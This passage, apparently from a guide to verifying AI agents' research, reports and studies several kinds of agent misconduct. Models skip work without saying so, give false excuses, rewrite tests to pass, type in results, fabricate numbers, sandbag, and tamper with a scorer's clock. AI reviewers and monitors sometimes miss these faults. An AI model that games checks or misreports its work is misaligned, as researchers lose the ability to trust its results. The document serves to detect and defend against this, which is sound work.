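The agents misinterpreted their measure because it depends on when the last photon arrives. Suppose nearly all the photons in an event arrive within 10 nanoseconds, but one arrives at 60. The first quarter of the time range then lasts 15 nanoseconds and contains every photon but that one. Without the late photon, it would last only 2.5 nanoseconds and contain far fewer. Electron events have many more photons, so they are more likely to include a few very late ones. At 25 metres, where only a handful of photons reach the detector,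 the measure was 0.51 for both particles. The agents' numbers were real and their method worked at 10 metres, but their explanation could not account for why it would fail farther away.

Another agent made a similar error after passing a test of honesty. Its instructions falsely stated that electrons have the higher early share. All five agents given this statement tested it and correctly rejected it. But this agent then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and defended the choice by claiming that a muon's path spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

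Eulig found this fault in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other frontier models. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus rate is about 8% to 42%. The count also depends on judgement, because the three agents without hints are at fault only if "a sharper early burst" is a claim about real time rather than about their own measure. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website gives 4 of 8 for the other models instead of 3. The full paper puts one of those runs in a separate category because its result didn't hold up on its own data, which may explain the difference.

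None of the agents without hints found a timing measure that worked across the range of distances, but all five agents given the formula for the early share applied it correctly. Eulig concludes that current agents are reliable tools but unreliable co-authors. He suggests testing an agent's claim under one condition the agent didn't try, which exposes claims that are too general. Catching the remaining cases required recalculating with a measure already known to be correct, which researchers working on a new question don't have.

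### Seeking apparent success or making ordinary mistakes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks many of these faults have a common cause. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large tasks that are hard to check. In one small project, he asked Opus 4.5 to replicate a paper on the "reversal curse", a model's tendency to learn "A is B" but not "B is A". Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the work without mentioning this in its report.

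Greenblatt calls this behaviour apparent-success-seeking. He suspects that models learn it because training on hard-to-check tasks rewards work that looks complete to the grader. He thinks it comes from habits that earned good scores in training, aided by self-serving reasoning, rather than from a deliberate plan.

His evidence is that the models tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check automatically. When he asked whether a model had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the models often gave excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist, but they responded much better to even a hint from a person.

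These could also be the ordinary errors of a limited system. In a long session, a model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier. It may detect the mismatch only when a direct question makes it compare its work with the instructions, so a quick admission doesn't prove that it had detected the mismatch before. Any system with limited ability will also fail most often on the hardest parts. And because most written reports describe finished work, a model that imitates them may drift towards claiming success even if the claim serves no goal.

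Greenblatt accepts some of this. He can't tell how much of the behavior in many of his examples comes from misalignment and how much from a lack of ability. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie, and he expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He also noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching its context limit. It may simply have learned to finish before the limit cut it off.

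The direction of the errors could help separate the two explanations. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes make a report too modest, for example by listing finished work as unfinished, whereas success-seeking should produce nearly all flattering errors. Transluce's rubric can't test this because it covers only flattering errors, and Zhang's team didn't report how many of the mismatched numbers made the results look better. Individual cases are ambiguous too. Kimi Code's typed-in benchmark results are hard to explain as a slip, but an agent could have written them as placeholders and never replaced them.

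The two explanations also imply different outcomes for newer models. If limited ability is the cause, agents' reports should become more accurate as models improve. If the cause is training on tasks that are hard to check, the appearance of the reports may improve faster than the work itself, which is Greenblatt's impression so far. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about the answer.

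Transluce's public sessions show a slight sign of improvement. The judge found overselling in 34.5% of 3,741 sessions with Opus 4.6 and in 17.4% of 46 sessions with the newer Opus 4.7. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.7 is about 9% to 31%, and Transluce warns against comparing models because people used them for different tasks.

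## How researchers can check an agent's results

An agent's report can misdescribe its run, so a researcher has to check the result against the run's files. These checks can take anywhere from minutes to weeks. It makes sense to start with the quickest, because finding a fault early saves the time the later checks would take.

| Check, cheapest first | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
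| 1. Read raw inputs and outputs | Wrong prompts, blank answers, refusals, nonsensical questions | Rare faults and errors in the arithmetic |
| 2. Count rows, missing values and failed calls | Lost, duplicated or failed items | Items that are present but wrong |
| 3. Recompute the headline number from the raw files with separate code | Scorer bugs, invented or outdated numbers | Faults in the raw files themselves |
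| 4. Run a case with a known answer, and one where the effect must vanish | Broken scorers, leaked answers | Faults that arise only in the real run |
| 5. Rerun everything from a clean environment with new random seeds | Missing files, unrecorded steps, lucky results | Bugs that repeat on every run |
| 6. Read the code that loads the data and computes the score | Typed-in results, silent fallbacks, test data used in training | Errors the reader doesn't recognise |
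| 7. Have someone else reimplement the result from its description | Coding mistakes, gaps in the description | Flaws in the design of the experiment |

### What the checks involve

Researchers can start by reading the data, the system's outputs and the evaluation results, since this needs no code. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter recommends spending an hour or two looking for anything strange in them. One of his PhD students did this before entering a research competition and found that much of the training data made no sense. Another student showed him a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, and Reiter told the student that the model had probably seen the test data. In a project that reproduced experiments from five papers, researchers found a bug in how the code prepared the outputs after noticing that two systems had exactly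 the same score.

A random sample shows what a typical item looks like, but extremes such as the shortest answers and the highest scores are also worth reading. A score of zero may mean that the model refused the task or never received the question. If the experiment tests agents, the average number of tool calls and the share of calls that succeeded will show whether the tools worked at all.

Counts are also easy to check. Matsen Group's *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025) advises researchers to use the data's documentation to work out what must be true of the output, such as the number of genetic sequences, and to make the program check it. The deception experiment should have 500 different questions, 1,000 answers, 1,000 labels and no blanks. A few lines of code can stop the run if any of these numbers is wrong.

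For the third check, the separate code should start from the saved answers rather than the agent's table of scores, and should not reuse the agent's functions. The Matsen Group suggests writing a short, very readable version that handles a small part of the data, checking it carefully, and confirming that the full program gives the same results on that part. An agent can write this version too, preferably in a new session where it can't see the first script, but it may make the same mistake again.

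A known-answer test for the deception scorer could use 20 handwritten answers, ten of them deceptive. If the scorer doesn't rate 50% of them as deceptive, something is broken. A researcher can also remove the effect on purpose, for example by shuffling the labels in a classifier's training data. The classifier should then do no better than guessing on new data. If it does clearly better, information about the answers is reaching it some other way.

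Researchers can rerun the experiment from a clean environment, but the code often fails to run. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a 2026 field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere, cites a study of more than 9,000 published R scripts. In a clean environment, 74% failed on the first run, and 56% still failed after automated cleaning. Researchers can then repeat the experiment with new random seeds to see how much of the result was due to chance.

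Reading the loading and scoring code takes more skill, because the reader has to know what correct code looks like. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, an author describes asking Claude Code to speed up a brain-imaging program by running it on his computer's graphics processor (GPU), which he knew little about. Claude Code claimed that the new program used the GPU. A quick test showed that it didn't, and that it was much slower than the original. Several hours of debugging showed that the algorithm he had supplied could not run on that GPU.

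A result can pass all seven checks and still not support its conclusion. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of an agent that changes the method, the dataset and a training setting all at once, then credits the method for the improvement. The numbers are real and reproducible, but they don't show which change caused the improvement. To catch this, a researcher has to list every difference between the two conditions, most easily by comparing their configuration files line by line.

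### A 12-point gain made of failed calls

Suppose the team also wants to know whether its new prompt affects the chatbot's accuracy. A coding agent tests the chatbot with each prompt on 500 hard maths problems, all with whole-number answers. The agent reports that accuracy rose from 40% to 52%. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

The new prompt makes the chatbot write longer answers, and 100 of its 500 calls time out. The script saves a blank answer for each timeout. The scorer marks an answer wrong only if it contains a number that differs from the correct one. A blank contains no number, so the scorer counts all 100 as correct. The chatbot solves 160 of the other 400 problems, so its total score is 260 out of 500, or 52%.

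| Check | What the team would see | Does it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read 20 random answers from the new prompt, with their scores | About four blanks marked correct | Yes, 99% of the time |
| 2. Count failed calls | 100 failures, all marked correct | Yes |
| 3. Recompute accuracy from the saved answers | 160 correct answers instead of 260 | Yes |
| 4. Score a file of blank answers | 100% instead of 0% | Yes |
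| 4. Shuffle the correct answers among the problems | Near 0% with the old prompt, about 20% with the new one | Yes |
| 4. Use the old prompt in both halves | No difference | No |
| 5. Rerun with new seeds | A gain of about 12 points again | No |
| 6. Read the scorer | A rule that passes any answer without a number | Yes, if the reader thinks of blanks |
| 7. Reimplement the experiment | No gain, or a loss | Yes, if the new scorer handles blanks properly |

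The team would probably find the fault at the first step and certainly at the second. The expensive rerun would make the false result look more solid, because the long answers would time out again. Using the old prompt in both halves is a sensible test for many faults, but it would miss this one because it removes the long answers that cause it.

The team still has to work out what the true result is. Counting the blanks as wrong gives the new prompt 32%, and leaving them out gives 40%. Neither figure can be fairly compared with the old prompt's 40%, because the problems that timed out were probably harder than average. Suppose the old prompt solved 184 of the 400 problems that the new prompt finished. Accuracy on those problems would have fallen from 46% to 40%, so the new prompt may have made the chatbot worse. The best solution is to rerun the 100 failed calls with a longer time limit.

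### How many transcripts to read

If a spot check of n randomly chosen transcripts finds no faults, the share of all transcripts that contain a fault could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If that share is f, the probability of finding no faults in n transcripts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the limit.

| Transcripts read, none with a fault | 3/n | Exact limit |
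|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

A researcher who reads 30 transcripts and finds no faults can be fairly confident that fewer than about 10% of the full set are faulty. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be much lower. If 1% of the transcripts were faulty, a sample of 30 would contain no faulty ones 74% of the time. If the researcher finds one faulty transcript in the 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

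The 30 transcripts must be a random sample, not the first 30 or 30 that the agent picked. The rule also applies separately to each condition, because a fault like the timeouts may affect only one prompt. A researcher who reads 15 transcripts from each prompt and finds no faults can rule out only rates above about 20% for each. Finally, the rule assumes that the reader notices every fault. If the reader notices only half of them, finding none in 30 transcripts rules out rates above about 20%, not 10%.

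Some faults need far less reading. If the script used the wrong prompt for every call, one complete request is enough to reveal it.

### Why passing tests is not enough

Programmers usually check code with automated tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. Tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. The scorer in the maths example could pass 50 tests that use well-formed answers and still count blank answers as correct.

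METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test results with human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. People had already completed these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and written tests for them. The agent couldn't see the tests, but 38% of its attempts passed all of them. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand to see whether the projects could use them without changes.

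None of the 15 submissions was ready to use, including the four that had passed every test. One of those four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed.

Four submissions are a very small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were usable, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were unusable. METR's own staff reviewed the submissions, and both projects have unusually high standards.

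METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better-controlled follow-up. Four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. The AI-written changes came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

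Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which has no effect on a research result, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the code gave wrong results. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and newer models may do better. In research too, passing a test may be weak evidence that code meets requirements the test doesn't cover.

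Tests are even weaker when the agent writes them. In *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) warn that agents often change a test so that it passes, or fill it with made-up data and dummy functions. They call these "paper tests". They recommend describing the required behaviour in tests before asking for the code, watching for changes to those tests, and adding a new test for every bug. For the maths scorer, it would have been enough to write one line in advance stating that a blank answer scores zero.

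A check can also be wrong when the code is right. Li and colleagues describe an agent that was building HelixForge, a tool that inserts known mutations into DNA data. A validation script reported an imbalance in the results, so the agent changed the tool. The imbalance came from the script, which had examined only part of the data. Running a new check on something already known to be correct can reveal this kind of mistake.

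### Teams with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026, accepted at *PNAS*), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested how well people check research with an AI's help. At seven events between February and November 2024, 288 researchers worked in 103 randomly assigned teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science article, look for errors in its code and data, and propose two further analyses to test its conclusions.

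Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to look at the article, code or data themselves. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
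| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the models are from 2024 and worked in a chat window. A current coding agent can run the original software and fix its own crashes. Brodeur and colleagues describe the figure as a likely lower bound. Reproducing a result in the study also meant only running the original authors' code and getting matching numbers.

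The comparison between the human-only and AI-assisted teams is more relevant today. The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams, where a major error is one that could affect the article's claims, such as a wrongly constructed variable. The evidence for this difference is moderate, with a p-value of 0.049 in a simple comparison and 0.006 after adjusting for factors such as the event and the team members' experience. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of known errors they missed.

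ChatGPT may have drawn the assisted teams' attention away from the code, or the human-only teams may have tried harder because they had no AI to rely on. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, a researcher with an AI assistant should still personally read some of the raw data and the scoring code.

Across all three groups, the study's teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors. So if experts spend a day checking a complicated analysis and find nothing, that is weak evidence that it is free of errors.

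### Scientific software with a known right answer

Checking is much easier when the correct output already exists. Li and colleagues describe eight projects, mostly in biology, in which researchers used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software. In most of them, the old program supplied the correct output. The researchers found that they could not rely on an agent's statement that it had finished, and in seven of the eight projects they put much of their effort into building the checks.

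One team had agents rewrite STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where fragments of genetic material belong in a genome. The team compared the old and new programs' results on 10,000 fragments from yeast. The agents got stuck at about 90% agreement. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse, and the agents kept undoing their own progress. The team then let the agents add debugging output to both programs, follow single fragments through each, and find where the two diverged. One recurring mistake was writing "greater than or equal to" where the original had "greater than". Agreement eventually exceeded 99.8%.

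Even that comparison missed some faults, because it covered only certain fields in the output. When the team ran the new program inside a complete analysis pipeline, they found it had added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average quality. The researcher who led another rewrite, RustQC, also found that many unusual cases appeared only in large, real datasets. The first version took days, but matching the old tools' output took another month.

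When no reference output exists, researchers can sometimes create one. In the bayesm project, agents rewrote a statistics package and added new methods, so the old package could not supply all the reference outputs. The new methods gave plausible results at first, but according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the agent had inverted a control setting, so the program used 1/x instead of x. Researchers found a separate bug only by testing the program on thousands of synthetic datasets.

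This test, simulation-based calibration, works in four steps:

1. Draw a "true" value at random from the range that the method assumes.
2. Generate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the method, which returns many plausible values, and record where the true value ranks among them.
4. Repeat thousands of times and plot the ranks.

If the method is correct, the true value is equally likely to have any rank, so the plot is flat. The bayesm plot sloped downward before the fix and was roughly flat afterward. The slope meant the method was biased, even though individual results looked reasonable.

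Researchers need to inspect other outputs themselves. For kuva, a program that draws scientific charts, the agent often claimed that a chart looked right when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong. Kuva's developer therefore had every test draw a chart, and he inspected more than 900 of the charts himself. In another of his projects, a data-compression library, the agent wrote invalid tests that passed, and he caught its incorrect shortcuts by reading the code after each round of changes.

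These projects show what worked for people who succeeded, but they don't show how often agents succeed. OpenAI, which sells a coding agent, collected the reports after the work was done, and the contributors measured most of the results themselves. One developer tried to convert his team's program with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in early 2025 and gave up. A similar attempt with newer agents succeeded in 2026. Better models made the job possible, but getting matching output still took a good deal of human questioning.

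Most experiments on language models have no old program to compare with, so the nearest substitute is a published score. Before testing a new prompt, the team can have the agent reproduce the same chatbot's published score on a standard benchmark, using the code that will send questions and score answers in the new experiment. If the agent's score doesn't match the published one, the new result will probably be wrong too.

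### Asking the agent to refute its own claim

Most agents receive a goal such as "find out whether the new prompt helps" and then look for evidence that it does. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents first try to prove a claim wrong. They argue that agents have made analyses so easy to produce that a significant result from one dataset is now weak evidence, because nobody sees the analyses that would have contradicted it.

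In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same data from a 2017–2018 American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no such link. Both had to use defensible methods but could choose, for example, which people to include and which other factors to adjust for. Each produced the result it was told to find.

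| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The paper gives the second result per 1 nmol/L, a different scale from the first, which makes the two hard to compare. On the same scale, the second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis is too imprecise to detect an effect this small, so the two results are compatible even though the agents drew opposite conclusions. The effect is tiny in any case, since the depression score runs from 0 to 27. The example still shows that an agent can reach a wanted conclusion through choices that each look reasonable, and a reader who saw only one report would have no reason to doubt it.

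Under the proposed standard, a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to disprove it. The agent lists other explanations for the result, such as a biased sample, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice in the analysis, and runs the checks most likely to reveal them. Researchers have always known they should do this, but they preferred to spend the time on their next paper. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers no longer have this excuse when an agent can run the checks at almost no cost.

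The team could tell an agent to assume that the 12-point gain is false and to list the ways it could have arisen. One possibility is that the two prompts had different numbers of failed calls. If so, the gain should vanish on the 400 problems that both prompts finished, and it does. Another possibility is that longer answers contain more numbers, which gives the scorer more chances to find the right one. The team could test this by scoring only the final number in each answer.

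Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and then combine the results in a way that limits false positives. It validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But POPPER only analyses existing databases. If the data are misleading, every test may be misleading in the same way, so Fa and Culjak also want agents to design new experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations. Such experiments are easier to run in language model research than in medicine, because the team can usually collect another 500 answers within hours.

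The approach has weaknesses. An agent that tends to seek apparent success may choose refutation tests that the claim is bound to pass. It may help to have a second agent choose the tests without knowing which result the team wants, though AI reviewers have faults of their own. A true claim can also fail a test by chance. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of a true claim, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reject it. The team should therefore decide before the tests run which failures would make it drop the claim. Fa and Culjak also offer no evidence that their standard reduces the number of false findings.

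### Setting up a project so that checks stay cheap

Most of these checks are quick only if the script saved the files they need. If it saved only final scores, researchers have to rerun the experiment to read the answers, count the failures or recompute the result.

Before the agent starts, the team writes a plan to check the results against. It covers the question, the conditions and the one thing that differs between them, the number of calls, the main measure, and what happens to failed calls and unreadable labels. The team should also write down the result it expects and what would count as surprising. For the maths experiment, the team might write "500 answers per prompt; retry failed calls three times; if more than 1% still fail, stop". The agent's script would then have stopped at the sixth call that still failed after its retries, since 1% of 500 is five, instead of reporting a gain.

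The script that calls the model should save each complete request and response, including error messages, with the time, model version and settings. To keep this raw data unchanged, the team should make the files read-only and save any cleaned or scored data in new files. The scorer should save one row per answer, with the answer's identifier, whether the call succeeded, the label and the score, so that anyone can sort or count the rows in a spreadsheet. The agent should not control how the final metric is computed.

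Researchers can use logged commands to trace how each number was produced. The simplest arrangement is a single script that turns the raw files into the final table, so anyone can regenerate the result with one command. Version control stores past versions of the code, so researchers can see what changed and when. Bridgeford and colleagues advise saving a version before every major change, so the team can return to it if the agent goes wrong. They also recommend asking for one specific improvement at a time and rerunning the tests after each, because agents sometimes break working code while tidying it.

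Larger projects need a record of failed attempts as well. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for running several Codex agents on one project. The agents keep a shared file that lists every approach, including those that failed, with its hypothesis, data, test, outputs and status. A reader can use this file to see whether a reported success was the only attempt or the best of 40. The agents must also give sample counts with their results, and some are assigned to check for leaked data, results that depend on the random seed, and exaggerated conclusions.

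Much of this advice comes from experience, not experiments. Bridgeford's team based its ten rules on its members' own use of coding tools, and wrote them for software that people will use more than once. For a short exploratory script, writing tests in advance or reimplementing the code in full may not be worth the effort. Even in a small project, though, researchers can read 30 answers and count the failed calls in an hour or two. Those two checks would have exposed the missing prompt, the blank answers and the false 12-point gain.

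## Using AI reviewers to check AI-produced research

A team that can't do all of these checks itself can assign some to an AI reviewer, a language model or coding agent that looks for faults in finished research. Which faults the reviewer can find depends on what the team gives it.

| What the reviewer receives | Faults it can find | Faults it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | Contradictions, impossible numbers, overstated conclusions | Anything the text omits or consistently misdescribes |
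| The paper, code and result files | Typed-in results, numbers that don't match the files, code that differs from the description | Discarded runs, checks that never happened |
| The full transcript as well | Discarded runs, invented checks, shortcuts | Bugs that neither the agent nor the reviewer recognises |
| A rerun of the code | Results that the code doesn't produce | Bugs that repeat on every run |

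No reviewer can find a fault by reading a paper if the fault leaves the text unchanged. In the maths experiment, the reported rise from 40% to 52% came entirely from blank answers. Another team could run the experiment properly, measure a real rise of the same size, and write an identical paper. A reviewer that sees only the text can't tell the two papers apart, so it will flag faulty papers as often as sound ones. If half of the papers are faulty, it will be right about half the time, and using a better model won't improve that. The most it can do is ask for the missing information, such as how many calls failed.

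### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults. Both systems can take a project from research question to finished paper without human help. The team invented a task so that the systems couldn't know the answers from training. The task was to build a classifier that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a row of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

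| Fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets of varying difficulty, each with a "best previous score" | Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones |
| Training on test data | Flip 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that an honest score can't be much above 80% or 70% | Neither system did this |
| Reporting only the flattering measure | Offer two equally valid measures and make one look worse | No sign of it, but the order of the measures in the instructions affected the choice |
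| Reporting the run with the best test score | Reverse the test scores of five finished runs | Both systems moved towards runs with high test scores |

In seven of the second test's 40 runs, a system used only part of the data it had received or generated its own data instead. Generated data contains no flipped labels, which probably explains how The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two runs and didn't mention it in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too.

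Neither system trained on the test data, but both used it to decide which run to report. With the original test scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the run with the best training and validation scores 82% of the time. After the team reversed the test scores, it chose that run 31.5% of the time and the run with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time. Picking the best of several test scores inflates the reported result, as with the 100 sets of random guesses in the coin-flip task.

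Luo's team then had an AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for these faults. For each fault, the team assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The reviewer received either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
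| Reporting only the flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting the run with the best test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, which is close to guessing. With the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. This comparison supports giving reviewers the files more cleanly than the review scores from Zhang's team do, because the same model did the reviewing in both conditions. But a 30% false alarm rate is high. If only one project in ten had a given fault, about 22% of the reviewer's flags would be correct.

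The files may also help less in practice. The systems had rarely or never trained on test data or misused a measure, so the team planted these two faults by hand. The files helped most with these two faults, perhaps because planted faults are easier to find. The study compared only two conditions, so it can't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably make better use of the files.

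### Tracing every number through the code

FabScore, a system from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE* (2026), checks a paper one number at a time. A coding agent works through four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and results section, and every figure, as a separate claim.
2. It reads the code and saved logs to see whether they support or contradict each claim.
3. If reading doesn't settle a claim, it runs the relevant code.
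4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper |
| Result fabrication | The data and procedure match, but the number doesn't |
| No code files | Nothing in the files relates to the claim |
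| Insufficient evidence | Some files relate to the claim but don't settle it |

If a claim has several faults, the agent reports the one that comes first in the order data, experiment, result. For example, one paper reported a success rate of 85.5% and defined it as the share of attempts that reached the goal. But the evaluation script counted no attempts. It added random noise to a hard-coded rate of 0.85, so the verdict was experiment fabrication.

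"Fabrication" here means any mismatch between the paper and its code, including honest mistakes, which is a wider meaning than in the earlier sections. Wrong formulas account for 24% of the experiment fabrications, and typed-in or simulated values account for 45%.

FabScore's reported precision is 98.6% with Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) as the agent and 80.1% with Codex (running GPT-5.4). Six people with experience in AI research checked the claims it flagged in 30 papers. Two people checked each claim separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of 144 flags from Claude Code and 270 of 337 from Codex. The checkers could see FabScore's verdict and explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

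The team did not measure FabScore's sensitivity, because people checked only the claims FabScore had flagged. But the two precision tests used the same 30 papers, so they set an upper limit on Claude Code's sensitivity. If people confirmed 270 of Codex's flags, the papers contained at least 270 real mismatches, and Claude Code found at most 142 of them, or 53%. This assumes both agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way. The team chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised fewer false alarms, so the rates below are probably too low.

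Chen's team applied FabScore to 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers. It verified 50.0%, left 28.8% unresolved, and classified 21.2% as fabricated. The measured fabrication rate ranged from 0.4% for FARS, a 2026 research system, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent, from 2025. Papers with a low fabrication rate can still be poor research. When reviewers compared FARS papers with their code, logs and raw outputs, the most common problem they found was flawed experimental design, according to *FARS* (2026). FabScore would verify a number from a badly designed experiment if the paper described it accurately.

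Some of the 144 papers came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written research, and already had AI reviews. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of these papers. According to an LLM judge, the AI reviews had raised concerns about 13.8% of the claims. They did best on data fabrication (51.9%) and worst on experiment fabrication (10.2%), which is often visible only in the code. Of the 49 reviews that had caught a fabrication, 63% did so by noticing a contradiction within the paper and only 4% by comparing the text with the code.

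### Transcripts with known labels

Researchers need reliably labelled transcripts to measure how accurately a reviewer reads them. In October 2025 METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, labelling 1,014 as harmless and 1,676 as showing some unwanted behaviour. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so it tests reviewers only on the transcripts people checked.

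Most of the unwanted behaviour is artificial. METR prompted the model to misbehave in 1,505 runs, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). Only 103 runs contain unprompted reward hacking.

METR had several models review transcripts and rate each one from 0 to 10. It set the cut-off so that a reviewer would flag 5% of the harmless runs, about as many false alarms as its staff could handle. At that cut-off, the best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If METR used all 103 reward-hacking runs, the 95% interval around the 87% figure is about 80% to 92%.

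If 30 of 1,000 transcripts contained reward hacking, such a reviewer would flag about 26 of them and 49 harmless ones. A person would then read about 75 transcripts instead of 1,000, and about a third of the flagged transcripts would contain reward hacking.

The reviewers missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program changed the clock that the scorer used, so that time seemed to pass 1,000 times more slowly. In a code comment, the agent called this a "performance trick". The reviewer, o4-mini, gave the run a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

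METR found the natural cases in MALT through suspicious scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the dataset probably contains little well-hidden cheating. Reviewers may do worse when cheating is hidden better. Access to the files may help them, as it seemed to help the judge in AutoResearchEval.

### Agents that reimplement published results

An agent can also check a result by writing new code from the paper's description, which avoids repeating bugs in the original code. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had Codex, running GPT-5.4, do this for four papers, mostly about using machine learning to solve or discover equations. Codex reimplemented each paper three times and was not allowed to use the authors' code.

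The agent first listed the claims it had to reproduce and wrote down what would count as a match for each, before judging its own results. It then wrote and ran the code, while a recorder saved every command, including failed ones. A separate program rejected any claimed match that lacked a successful run, a recorded comparison or a place in the final report. The program also compared files to catch figures copied from the paper.

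All 158 claims passed, and each run took 1.2 to 13 hours. But the agent had chosen both the claims and the rules for what counted as a match. It divided one paper into 8 claims in two runs and 25 in the third. For another paper, only 5 of 11 claims had the same type of rule in all three runs.

The researchers therefore also set their own limits for 13 numbers, based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Across the three runs, 37 of the 39 reproduced values were within these limits. The agent had counted one of the other two as a match, even though its error was 4.8% and the limit was 1%.

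The study shows that a recent agent can reproduce sound results from text alone, but it does not show that the agent would reject a false result. None of the four papers contained a result known to be false, so an agent that declared every claim a match would also have scored 158 out of 158. The papers date from 2016 to 2023, so GPT-5.4's training data may have included other implementations of their methods. If a reimplementation fails, someone still has to find out whether the paper or the new code is wrong.

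### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% (0.20 × 0.20). If they miss exactly the same faults, both will miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m(1 − m)

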